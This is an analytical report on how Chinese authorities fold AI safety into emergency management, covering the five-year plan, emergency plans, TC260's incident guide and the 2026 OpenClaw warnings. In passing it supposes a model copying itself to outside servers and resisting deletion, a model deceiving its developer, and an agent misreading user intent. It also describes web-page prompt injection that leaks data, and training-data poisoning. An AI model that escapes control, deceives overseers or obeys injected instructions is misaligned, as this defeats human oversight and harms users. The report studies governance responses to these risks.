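On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture and Xi gives a speech. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) explains that the sessions take place roughly every six weeks and that the only previous one on AI was in October 2018. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account is a Xinhua report, which summarizes what Xi said. There is no public transcript.

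One of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech covers risk. In the translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), Xi said AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges". To ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence", he called on officials to speed up work on laws, policies, norms and ethical standards, and to "build a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system".

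AI Safety in China (2025) found that the government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI, and took it to suggest greater concern. The Chinese is slightly less alarming than the English. Xinhua used 前所未有 ("never before existing") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never before encountered") for the risks. The second term describes how unfamiliar the risks are rather than how large. Unfamiliar risks are still harder to prepare for, which is presumably why Xi went on to ask for monitoring.

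Xi's request for monitoring, warning and emergency response was also more specific than the plenum's call for oversight. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk thought it showed the influence of scientists who worry about extreme risks. The contributor compared it with a list of priorities that the China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at a summit in Paris two months earlier. The association is a new body that represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, and its list included early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the contributor's view, Xi had adopted the experts' idea but left out the word "existential".

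A simpler explanation is that monitoring and early warning are standard terms in Chinese security policy. The Third Plenum decision uses them for biosafety and for national security as a whole, and question 95 of the study guide explains that the aim in every field of national security is to move from reacting after the fact to "preemptive warning and rapid response". Xi could have taken the whole formula from existing security policy without having seen a paper on runaway AI.

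Both explanations may be true. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who had joined Western scientists in warning of extinction, has lectured at three Politburo sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Someone with his background would naturally see an early warning system as a response to extreme risks as well as to floods.

"Controllability" is just as hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the same speech Xi called for an "autonomous, controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning chips and programs that don't depend on foreign suppliers. In the passage on risk, "controllable" comes after "safe" and "reliable", so it probably refers to how the technology behaves. Ten days before the session Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the same slogan in an essay in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, and AI Safety in China said this suggested concern about loss of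 control. But the slogan was already familiar, so its use is weak evidence of that concern. The essay also discusses foreign attempts to block China's technological progress, and control over AI means something quite different in that context.

Other features of the session suggest that it was not focused on frontier models. The official account contains no reference to generative or general AI, and the headline is about self-reliance and practical applications. Zheng Nanning, the professor who gave the lecture, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition and has rarely discussed large models in public. But Zheng has warned that people have used technology in ways that "cause disasters for humanity", and Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of general AI. The Party chooses and rehearses these lecturers carefully, so it has at least been willing to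 hear from scientists who take such risks seriously.

Study sessions usually confirm and publicize the leader's views, and ChinaTalk's contributor cautioned against treating this one as a change of policy. The contributor wrote that, nine months after the plenum, the promise of an AI oversight system had still produced nothing substantial. But a leader's words at a session can later become instructions to ministries. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, for example, quoted a 2019 study session. Xi's words on AI appeared in a more authoritative document within a year.

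### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. It runs until 2030 and influences budgets and officials' careers. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, most of them about developing and using it. The previous plan briefly mentioned "AI safety technology innovation", while the new one addresses safety in several sections.

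The central passage calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", with safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. The last three come almost word for word from Xi's speech. The plan adds the life cycle, which runs from a system's design and training, through its release and use, to its retirement. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post report on the draft, adds that the government intends to define more clearly what developers, operators and users are each responsible for. The plan also strengthens two existing CAC tools, algorithm registration and security assessments.

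Life-cycle management could include much of what English-language safety researchers want. The term covers both testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release and checking training data for people's medical records. The plan sets no thresholds and lists no tests that would favor one over the other. Its only examples of risk are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", all of which were already familiar to the CAC.

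The examples count against Sheehan's suggestion that the leadership doesn't include deepfakes in what it means by AI safety. He was speaking in 2024 about a different text, and the plan may cover AI governance in general. Still, the plan illustrates the dangers of AI with a fake video rather than an industrial disaster or a machine out of control.

Concordia AI's analysts suggest that the plan lacks detail because it has to remain relevant for five years, and general procedures stay relevant longer than a list of threats. This is reasonable, since AI models can change greatly within months. It explains why the list is short, but not why the drafters filled it with present harms when they could easily have added a phrase about future ones.

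Jobs receive much more attention. Several sections contain promises to monitor AI's effect on the labor market, help workers keep their jobs or retrain, and support those who lose them. The drafters also expected AI to create jobs. Employment was also the first harm in the 2024 study guide, which makes it one of the most consistent concerns in the Party's texts. Mass unemployment fits neither of the two readings, because it isn't an accident that an emergency service can respond to and it is far from extinction. But it could threaten social stability, which the Party values highly.

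The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to AI Safety in China, the term for general AI had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The Chinese phrase (通用人工智能) can mean either artificial general intelligence in the English sense or general-purpose AI, a description that already fits large language models. The word "exploring" does not commit anyone to a date or a method. Much English-language writing on extinction starts from general AI, but in the plan it is a research goal with no particular danger attached to it.

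Public safety agencies also have a role in the plan as users of AI. The draft includes a pledge to "deepen the application of AI in security governance", including early warning, command and immediate response. The same officials who may have to handle an AI emergency are therefore supposed to rely on AI in emergencies of every kind. AI is listed as a hazard alongside floods and epidemics, but it is the only one also meant to help with the others. This gives the government a reason to care about reliability that is unrelated to runaway systems, because people can die if an inaccurate warning system misses a flood.

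### The rest of the 2026 Two Sessions

The legislature approves five-year plans at the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of the legislature and a national advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. Officials also publish many other documents there, and AI Safety in China reviewed the 2026 documents that touch on AI.

Premier Li Qiang's work report ranks highest among them because it sets the whole government's priorities for the year. In it, Li called for "improving AI governance", the first time those words had appeared in such a report, but he did not say what needed improving. He was more specific about adoption, calling for faster use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and praising Chinese open-source models.

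The annual report of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has less authority than the premier's but is more specific about safety. It calls for faster work on "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, the agency mentioned only integrating safety and ethics into research and applications. The agency usually pushes for growth and oversees computing infrastructure, so its call for a framework matters more than the same call from a body with no influence over investment. But "risk prevention and control" is again standard Chinese administrative language.

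The legislature's Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation in its own report, in nearly the same words as the year before. At a press conference, the minister of industry and information technology "especially emphasize[d]" safety and insisted that AI must "remain under the control of people". The remark isn't binding, but it shows that calling for human control in public had become easy, even for the head of a ministry that favors rapid adoption.

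The most concrete proposal for emergencies came from Miao Wei, a former head of that ministry. In a long *People's Daily* article, he suggested that several government departments jointly set up a system for managing AI security emergencies and hold regular drills. He also wanted stronger legal and ethical rules, and a "sandbox" where companies could test AI products under supervision. His seniority and the choice of newspaper gave the proposal prominence, but it was a personal suggestion. Miao sits on the standing committee of the advisory conference, whose members can make proposals but cannot pass laws.

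Outsiders would learn more from drills than from another general call for emergency response, because participants have to rehearse a specific scenario. Police and banks would handle most of the response to a wave of voice-cloning fraud, but if a model had copied itself onto servers abroad, the government would need help from its developers, cloud companies and probably foreign governments. Miao stressed that AI risks cross borders and gave cybercrime as one example, which suggests a scenario closer to the fraud case, although his proposal could also cover a self-copying model.

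Qi Xiangdong, another member of the conference, gave the plainest warning about loss of control. He said that AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" abilities and wider permissions, and that it could make cyberattacks far easier. He proposed using more AI in cyber defense. Qi chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, so he has a commercial interest in that proposal, though he may be right about the danger. His statement carries the least authority of any in this group.

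The strongest argument for the public-safety reading is that the Party put AI at the end of a list of ordinary hazards and prescribed the usual monitoring, warning and response. The examples its drafters gave were harms that regulators already knew. The best argument against this reading is that the drafters left the category open. Biosafety covers pandemics as well as laboratory accidents, and "unpredictable" risks over a system's whole life can include the loss of human control. An agency could address that danger without new permission from the Party, as TC260 did when it included the possibility that AI will become uncontrollable in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released less than two months after the plenum decision.

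## The national emergency plan of 2025 and its provincial versions

In April 2025, Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China already had a system that did these things for floods, factory explosions and epidemics. The Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, had added AI to that system in a new national emergency plan, which they published on February 25, 2025, to replace one from 2005. The plan sets out who must do what in an emergency in far more detail than the Third Plenum decision, but it has only a few words on AI, and their meaning depends on how the rest of the system works.

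### Categories, grades and colors

Under the plan, an emergency incident is one that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and calls for emergency measures. The four legal categories cover the following incidents, and the type of incident largely determines which national agency coordinates the response.

| Category | Main examples | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Floods, droughts, storms, earthquakes, landslides, forest fires | Ministry of Emergency Management |
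| Accident disasters | Industrial and transport accidents, oil spills, nuclear accidents, fires, pollution, cyber and data incidents | Ministry of Emergency Management for work safety; environment ministry for pollution; CAC for cyber and data incidents |
| Public health incidents | Epidemics, mass poisonings, unsafe food or drugs, animal diseases | National Health Commission for health emergencies |
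| Social security incidents | Crime, terrorism, mass protests, ethnic and religious incidents, financial incidents | Ministry of Public Security |

"Social security" here means public order and has nothing to do with pensions.

The system uses three four-level scales that are easy to confuse. If officials expect an incident, they issue a warning, coded red, orange, yellow or blue from highest to lowest. They grade the incident itself as extremely serious, serious, fairly serious or ordinary. They also choose a response level from one to four, which determines how much the government mobilizes. The response level can differ from the grade. Under Jiangxi's emergency plan, for example, officials are to consider their own capacity to cope as well as the incident's grade, so a poor county might respond at a high level to something a large city would treat as routine. Social security incidents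 have separate grading rules, and the plan provides for colored warnings only in the other three categories.

If a chemical plant explodes, the company must immediately try to contain the damage and report to the local authorities. The county takes command if officials first judge the accident to be ordinary, the city if they judge it fairly serious, and the province if they give it one of the two highest grades. When an incident crosses a boundary, the areas involved respond together or the level of government above them takes over. For extremely serious incidents, the central leadership decides on the response and can set up a national headquarters that includes military officials. Local officials must immediately report any incident that could grow into one of the two highest grades, whatever its current grade.

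The Party and the government share command. In Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people with the rank of a province, the Party secretary and the mayor jointly head the emergency headquarters. Once officials have issued a warning, they may evacuate people, close public places and suspend schools, factories and transport, even if no emergency has occurred yet.

### The passage on AI

The national plan mentions AI only in section 3.2.1, which requires local authorities and government departments to improve their monitoring of a long list of subjects. The list begins with weather, rivers and earthquakes, continues through major hazard sources, critical infrastructure, infectious diseases, animal epidemics, and food and drug safety, and ends with financial anomalies, network data security and AI safety (人工智能安全). The purpose is to find early signs of anything that might lead to an emergency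 incident and to recommend warnings and countermeasures.

Zhang and colleagues treated this list as a sign that officials fear AI catastrophes, but it also includes plant pests, traffic conditions and the movement of people. Officials watch crowds because a crush can start in one. The drafters may likewise have listed AI because it can set off emergencies of many kinds and sizes.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) drew a more modest conclusion, that officials were integrating AI into emergency planning and that detailed measures for frontier AI were still to come. This fits the text better, because the plan doesn't assign AI monitoring to any particular agency or say what would count as a warning sign. Concordia AI also reported that the Politburo held a study session on public safety three days after the plan came out. The session again grouped AI with disaster prevention, work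 safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for prevention in all of them.

In section 1.3, the drafters defined the four categories of emergency and gave examples of each, but did not mention AI. If AI caused an emergency, officials would presumably classify it by its effects. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, officials could treat it as a cybersecurity incident, which falls under accident disasters, and the CAC would coordinate the response. If a chatbot helped someone release a pathogen, the health commission would deal with the outbreak while the police looked for the culprit. A market crash set off by trading software would be a social security incident, because the plan puts financial incidents in that category. The drafters noted that incidents of different types are often connected, and told officials to analyze each case and coordinate the response.

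Loss of control is harder to classify. A model that copied itself onto outside servers and resisted deletion would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, but if it had not yet hurt anyone, officials would have trouble deciding how serious it was. The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) leaves grading standards to the State Council or a department it designates, and the national plan has no such standards for AI. TC260's 2025 emergency guide for generative AI services fills part of this gap, but a guide has much less authority than the plan.

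Two general provisions of the plan are more useful to the catastrophic-risk reading than the list is. The plan tells officials to practice "bottom-line thinking" and "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维), and to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, highly dangerous and outside normal experience. A runaway AI system fits this description rather well, but so does a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, and nothing in the text suggests that the drafters had AI in mind. In a Xinhua article of June 2026, the flood researcher Sun Hongquan used the same two phrases about preparing for the rainy season. The instruction to raise the response level could still matter, since it would let officials respond strongly to a new kind of AI incident before anyone had written a grading standard for it.

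### Jiangxi and Chongqing

Provinces base their own emergency plans on the national one. Jiangxi, an inland province in the southeast, issued a new plan in August 2026. Its monitoring list is nearly identical to the national list and also ends with AI safety, after infectious diseases, food and drug safety, financial anomalies and network data security. Major hazard sources come earlier in the same sentence.

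Jiangxi's drafters did edit the list, though they made few changes. They removed deserts and the sea, which the province lacks, replaced grassland with meadows, and added research into how one risk sets off another. They kept AI safety, so they at least did not consider it irrelevant to Jiangxi. But removing a phrase that appears in a central document is politically riskier for a province than keeping it, so its inclusion is weak evidence of how worried Jiangxi's officials were.

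Chongqing's emergency plan, from June 2026, replaced one from 2007 and is more closely fitted to local conditions. Its examples of natural disasters start with long spells of hot, sunny weather, and its accident disasters include gas explosions and fires in tall buildings. It also lists cybersecurity incidents as accident disasters. The city's internet regulator, the local counterpart of the CAC, coordinates cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents, while the emergency management bureau handles natural disasters and work safety.

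The monitoring section of Chongqing's plan requires officials to set up monitoring for each of the four categories and feed the data into the city's digital command centers, but it doesn't list individual hazards. It therefore omits AI safety, which Jiangxi and the central authorities include in the same passage of their plans. The omission is probably a side effect of shortening the text rather than a sign of less concern about AI, because the passage also leaves out earthquakes and infectious diseases.

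None of the three plans makes AI a separate category or lists it as an example of an accident disaster, although cybersecurity incidents are classified that way both nationally and in Chongqing. Writers who say that China treats AI like an industrial accident are therefore drawing an analogy. The analogy is reasonable because many AI failures would first reach officials as cyber incidents, but the CAC, rather than the ministry that investigates mine explosions, would then be in charge.

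### What treating AI as an industrial accident would mean

China's well-developed approach to industrial accidents, which is based on the Work Safety Law, makes the comparison with AI more concrete. The law's 2021 amendments make the business that carries out an activity primarily responsible for safety, with the government supervising it. The person who runs the business is the "first responsible person" and answers for safety as a whole. Applied to AI, this approach would make the company and its chief executive primarily responsible, much as European and American rules do.

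The law also requires businesses to act before any accident occurs. They must grade their risks and control each one according to its grade, and they must keep looking for hazards (隐患), such as a blocked fire exit or a faulty valve, and fix them. In its emergency-system plan of October 2026, Jiangxi proposes to build on this by refining the criteria for recognizing hazards in each industry, improving companies' schemes for rewarding staff who report hazards internally, and encouraging the public to report them too.

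Inspection works well when inspectors know what a hazard looks like, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may have no visible sign. An AI inspector would therefore need something closer to the capability tests in Western safety frameworks than to a factory checklist. The work-safety approach does not rule out such tests, but it does not provide them.

The 2021 amendments extended these duties to "emerging industries" such as the platform economy, which includes delivery and ride-hailing apps. This shows that lawmakers were willing to apply the law to technology companies. However, they singled out only two duties, which were to set up a system of safety responsibility and to train workers. An AI company could meet both and still release a model that endangered people outside the company.

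The authorities grade an accident by the harm it has done. The thresholds come from the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007), and an accident needs to meet only one of the three figures to fall into a grade.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |
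| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan |
| Fairly serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan |

These figures appear to be current. A copy of the regulation on a Fujian government website gives its 2007 dates and lists no later amendment. In November 2026, the State Council amended 14 sets of rules and repealed four, but its stated aims were to reduce local planning work and to update old rules to match newer laws and government reorganizations. Neither aim concerns how officials grade accidents. The 2007 regulation does not cover pollution, nuclear facilities or defense research, and it lets the work safety regulator add grading rules jointly with other departments.

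The Chinese thresholds are lower than California's in some respects. An accident that killed 30 people and injured nobody else would receive the highest Chinese grade but would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The highest Chinese grade also starts at about $14 million in losses, at seven yuan to the dollar, while California's threshold is $1 billion. But an accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold and receive only the second-highest Chinese grade.

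The more important difference for AI is at the top of the scale, where a factory fire with 30 deaths and an accident with 30,000 would receive the same grade. This is adequate for mines and factories, because the highest grade already brings in the central government. But grading AI incidents this way would not show whether officials expected thousands of deaths or millions. The scale also has no equivalent to Bostrom's distinction between disasters that humanity can recover from and those that it cannot.

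Grading by harm also leaves out events that have not yet hurt anyone. The Chinese accident regulation covers only accidents that cause casualties or direct losses. It would not cover a model's deception of its developer, which can be a reportable incident in California. Under the work-safety approach, such deception would be closer to a hazard, which the company should find and correct itself.

The State Council already uses a different measure for accidents in one complex technical system, the power grid. In August 2026 it revised the regulation on electric power accidents, with effect from January 2027. The regulation has the same four grades, but they depend on how badly an accident disrupts the grid or the supply of electricity, so a blackout can count as extremely serious even if nobody dies. Companies must preserve operating data and fault recordings for investigators, and staff may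 shut down equipment immediately if an accident threatens people or machinery. Grid controllers may cut off customers or split the network to prevent a wider collapse.

A regulator could adapt much of this for AI. It could grade an incident by how many computers a model had reached or how long its operators had lost control of it, require companies to keep their logs, and give someone the authority to shut the system down. Such a rule would fit easily within Chinese accident law and address loss of control, one of the main fears in English-language safety research, so the public-safety approach is compatible with that concern in principle. But the State Council wrote these rules for electricity, and it grades blackouts using decades of experience with power failures, while AI regulators have no comparable experience.

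### Inquiry and punishment

After an extremely serious incident, the State Council sends an investigation team or the central leadership authorizes a department to lead the inquiry. Under the national emergency plan, investigators must establish the cause, the course of events, the losses and who was responsible. They report to the central leadership, and the findings become the basis for compensation and punishment. The government must also publish the results in accordance with its rules. According to Xinhua's summary of the changes, the revised power regulation also requires officials to check afterward whether companies have made the recommended improvements and to publish that assessment.

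Severe punishments can apply to accidents far smaller than a catastrophe. Under a 2015 judicial interpretation, a work-safety offense that causes one death or three serious injuries can bring up to three years in prison. For some of these offenses, managers, investors and whoever actually controls the company can be liable, as well as the workers on site. SB 53, by comparison, relies on fines.

Under State Council rules from 2001, heads of local governments who neglected their duties could also face administrative penalties or prosecution for the most serious fires, traffic accidents, mine disasters and building failures. They had to hold a meeting on preventing such accidents at least once a quarter. The national emergency plan keeps the principle of holding officials responsible for neglect, and also applies it to those who fail to write the required emergency plans or hold regular drills.

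This gives officials a strong reason to take a hazard seriously once they are clearly responsible for it. It may also give them a reason to hide accidents, which is presumably why the rules repeatedly prohibit late, false or concealed reports. The incentive is weak for AI as long as responsibility is unclear. A mayor knows who will be blamed if a coal mine floods, but the plans do not specify which official would answer for a model that was trained in one province, ran on servers in another and caused harm in a third.

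### AI as a hazard and AI as a tool

Most Chinese writing on AI and emergency management is about using AI to deal with floods, fires and accidents, rather than about emergencies caused by AI. Both subjects share a vocabulary, so a search for the two terms can make official concern about AI look much greater than it is. The grammar usually shows which subject a text is about. In the national plan, officials monitor "AI safety", which makes AI the source of danger, whereas in phrases such as "AI empowers emergency management" or "deep integration of AI and emergency management", AI is a tool for dealing with other dangers.

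The best-known example of the tool is Jiu'an, which the Ministry of Emergency Management launched in March 2025 and built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jiang (2025), in *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*, describes how Jiu'an uses an inspector's photographs of a workplace to identify possible hazards, find the relevant legal provisions and suggest corrections. It also scans video for smoke, dust and dangerous crowding, and during the 2025 flood season it turned weather alerts into lists of tasks for officials. The ministry trained it on regulations, technical documents and past cases, mostly about dangers such as mining, chemicals and floods. The launch shows that the ministry trusts AI enough to use it, but doesn't show whether the ministry is worried about AI's risks.

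Even the national emergency plan, which lists AI as something to monitor, was soon used to argue for using more AI. In April 2025 an institute at Peking University devoted an issue of its newsletter on digital cities to AI in emergency management. The editors presented the new plan as an occasion to ask how AI could help carry it out. The institute publishes the newsletter with a laboratory it runs jointly with Inspur, a server manufacturer.

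The State Council's plan for the emergency system from 2026 to 2030 also treats AI mainly as a tool. The council approved the plan on May 21, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), and released it in June. It covers work safety and natural disasters. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes five main tasks, 17 key projects and a general shift toward preventing incidents. That summary does not list AI among the hazards.

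Liu Wenxin's (2026) commentary for the *People's Daily* app, *路线图来了！未来5年现代化应急体系这样建*, gives the fullest description of AI's role. The plan promotes integrating AI with emergency management and building a shared large model as a base, so that officials can recognize risks earlier, respond to warnings faster and direct rescues more precisely. The *Securities Times* headline was about the computing power for this work. Liu's examples of dangers are mines, chemicals, fireworks, electric bicycles and portable chargers. The plan's binding targets are a 15% fall in deaths from work accidents and a 33% fall in such deaths relative to economic output.

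The Ministry of Emergency Management's own agenda is similar. *应急管理部:2026年将重点聚焦自然灾害防治等* (Huang Taoming, 2026) lists the ministry's 2026 priorities as natural disasters, work safety, disaster warnings, local emergency management and fire safety.

These texts suggest that the ministry which handles explosions and earthquakes has not made AI one of its main concerns. They are weaker evidence that Chinese emergency officials in general are not preparing for an AI disaster, because AI may be absent from the ministry's plans only because an AI hazard would most naturally fall to the CAC.

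Jiangxi's two plans show the difference between listing a hazard and preparing for it. In August 2026 the province told its officials to monitor AI safety. In October it issued its own emergency-system plan, based on the national one, which calls for better risk assessment in "emerging fields" but does not name AI there. Low-altitude flight, the Chinese term for drones and other small aircraft, did receive a commitment to its own emergency plan. These aircraft can fall on people, a kind of accident that emergency services already understand.

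## The 2025 emergency guide for generative AI services, and the OpenClaw warnings of 2026

China's closest equivalent to an emergency plan for AI is a guide that TC260 released on September 22, 2025, for companies that run chatbots and other generative AI services. The guide covers details that the national emergency plan left open, such as which events count as AI incidents, how to grade them and what a company should do when one occurs.

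TC260 had released a draft for comment on December 18, 2024, with four grades and the same grading criteria as the final guide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The draft came out two months before the national plan and four months before Xi asked the Politburo for an AI emergency response system, so specialists were working on the idea before the leadership endorsed it in public.

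### Types and grades

TC260 took its ten incident types from a 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986, as Zhang and colleagues note. The standard's types are malicious software, cyberattacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behavior (such as unusual traffic), force majeure, and a last category for everything else. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) mentions only three of them by name, and AI Safety in China gives examples of the same three:

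- Information content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, as defined in existing AI standards.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

The grades run from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists three criteria: the importance of the AI service and data affected, the severity of business losses, and the level of social harm. AI-generated misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security would be Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Deaths and injuries, which help decide the grade of an industrial accident, are not a separate criterion, though they would presumably count as social harm.

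The CAC's binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on November 1, 2025, give a better idea of the numbers involved. Their grading annex draws on the same national standard, as CBL Translations' English version shows. In a 2023 draft of the annex, an incident would normally receive the top grade if it leaked the personal data of more than 100 million people, caused direct losses of 100 million yuan, or disrupted water, power, heating or transport for more than 10 million people. The same grade would apply if hackers put illegal content on a government portal or major news site and people forwarded it 100,000 times on social media. The final thresholds may differ, but the draft is a good guide to what the regulator considers serious.

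### One incident from start to finish

*China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) reports that the draft of TC260's guide included a case in which an AI system gave out misleading medical information. For example, a popular chatbot might start recommending dangerous doses of a common drug because someone has tampered with its training data. Digital Policy Alert's *China* and AI Safety in China describe the steps the chatbot's provider should follow.

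Before an incident happens, the company should have a plan for each type and level of incident, a trained response team that holds drills, and keyword libraries and test questions that it updates regularly. While the chatbot is running, software monitors its inputs, outputs, internal parameters and traffic, and sends an alert if something looks wrong.

After an alert, the team determines the type and level of the incident and activates the matching plan. It might suspend the chatbot and retrain the model on clean data. The company should notify regulators immediately if the incident is Level 3 or higher, while Level 4 incidents go through routine reporting. Engineers test the repaired service during recovery. Afterward, the company audits its response, updates its manuals and runs simulations.

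The CAC's binding rules add a deadline, which the law firm Han Kun says is four hours for an initial report on any incident in the top three grades, though it may be one hour in tightly regulated sectors such as finance. A company must also inform the local police within 24 hours if the incident involves a crime such as hacking. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives one hour as the general limit, but Han Kun's more detailed account suggests that the one-hour limit is the exception.

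These reporting rules have a gap that matters for catastrophic risk. In the CAC's explanation of the rules, a cybersecurity incident has to harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them. The tampered medical chatbot would qualify, but a chatbot that helped someone grow a pathogen might not, because every computer involved could be working normally.

Zhang and colleagues present the guide's stages as the four phases of the Emergency Response Law, which end with recovery and reconstruction. The guide's stages are similar, but its last one is review and improvement. Lexis China reports that the detailed preparation measures come from GB/T 20985.1, an older standard for information security incidents, and AI Safety in China also found that the guide closely follows existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. TC260 applied emergency management to AI, but it used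 the procedures that computer security teams follow for hacking and server failures rather than the plans for floods and epidemics.

### What it leaves out, and how much force it has

The guide contains very little about frontier risks. AI Safety in China found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but "no references to other dangerous misuse risks or loss of control risks". One example in the guide is an AI system "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques", which TC260 put under information content, along with illegal text. The guide treats such help as unacceptable output, whereas an American company's safety framework would treat it as a sign of a dangerous ability to test for before release.

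The consultancy Trivium China also saw the guide as mainly about content, as the title of its *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) indicates. TC260 knew about the larger risks, because in the same month it released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that covers loss of control. TC260 evidently did not yet think that companies running chatbots needed an emergency procedure for that risk.

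Nobody is legally required to follow the guide. According to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), the committee's secretariat issued it as part of a series. A January 2026 draft from the same series describes these publications as technical documents for publicizing standards and offering practical guidance. However, TC260 wrote the guide to help carry out the CAC's binding Interim Measures, so a regulator could use it to judge whether a company had behaved responsibly.

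The industry ministry's emergency plan for data incidents also has four grades, but it carries more authority because it comes from a ministry and puts a leadership group within that ministry in charge of the response. A committee's secretariat cannot give ministries such orders.

TC260 has since gone somewhat further on human control. Its January 2026 draft on the safe use of AI calls for plans for human takeover, rollback and emergency shutdown. The big data center of the Ministry of Emergency Management helped draft it, so that ministry has some part in work on AI safety. In May 2026 TC260 released another reference document, which calls for emergency response and human intervention at key stages and for ensuring that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans", as World Internet Conference (2026) reports. China's industry ministry is also among the sources of a draft international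 guideline from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, titled *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026).

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025, the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, which took effect in January 2026. Although it is law, the clause requires less of companies than the guide recommends. It commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

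The clause is in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding duties for developers. Monitoring and assessment are now a statutory aim, which may help a ministry that wants to write stricter rules later. But in an emergency, a company's duty would come from another part of the same law, which requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's deadlines are based on that older provision, which is not specific to AI.

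### The OpenClaw warnings

In early 2026, OpenClaw spread quickly in China. It is free software that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its user's computer, such as opening files, sending messages and running programs. An agent like OpenClaw may delete the wrong files if it misunderstands a request, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. AI Safety in China describes how the authorities responded.

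| Date in 2026 | Who issued the warning | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | The industry ministry's vulnerability database | "Relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Hidden instructions in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data; misreading what the user wants; malicious plugins; known software flaws |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Use of the agent to spread misinformation |

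The security ministry called its guidance the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after OpenClaw's lobster mascot, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. CNCERT followed with separate practical advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw safely, and to choosing a cloud service to run it on. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association of companies, collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their security.

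Most of these risks are familiar from ordinary software. The exception is misreading the user's intentions, which can lead an agent to do something nobody asked for, even when no attacker is involved. This is a very small case of what researchers mean by loss of control. CNCERT listed it alongside malicious plugins, as another fault for users to guard against. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework later covered agent risks more fully.

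AI Safety in China's account does not mention the Ministry of Emergency Management, or any agency citing the 2025 emergency guide or declaring a formal emergency grade. The first three warnings came from bodies under three separate authorities: the industry ministry, the CAC (CNCERT's parent, according to the Carnegie Endowment), and the security ministry. Each body warned about the dangers closest to its own work.

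One likely reason is that the authorities were dealing with weaknesses in a product and had no single large incident to grade. The guide also fits OpenClaw poorly. It is meant for companies that provide a service and can monitor its inputs and outputs and suspend it. Many people ran OpenClaw on their own machines, so no company could turn off every copy. Cloud providers could still act for many users at once, which may be why the AI Industry Alliance concentrated on them. A model that had copied itself onto outside servers would pose the same problem in a much worse form.

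### Does this approach act too late?

People who worry about catastrophe can object that incident response starts only once harm is visible, when a pathogen may already have spread or a model may have escaped its operators. The usual reply is that preparation and monitoring come first in the Chinese system, and both the guide and the OpenClaw episode partly support this. Two of the guide's four stages come before any harm, and the agencies warned the public about what could go wrong with OpenClaw without waiting for a disaster.

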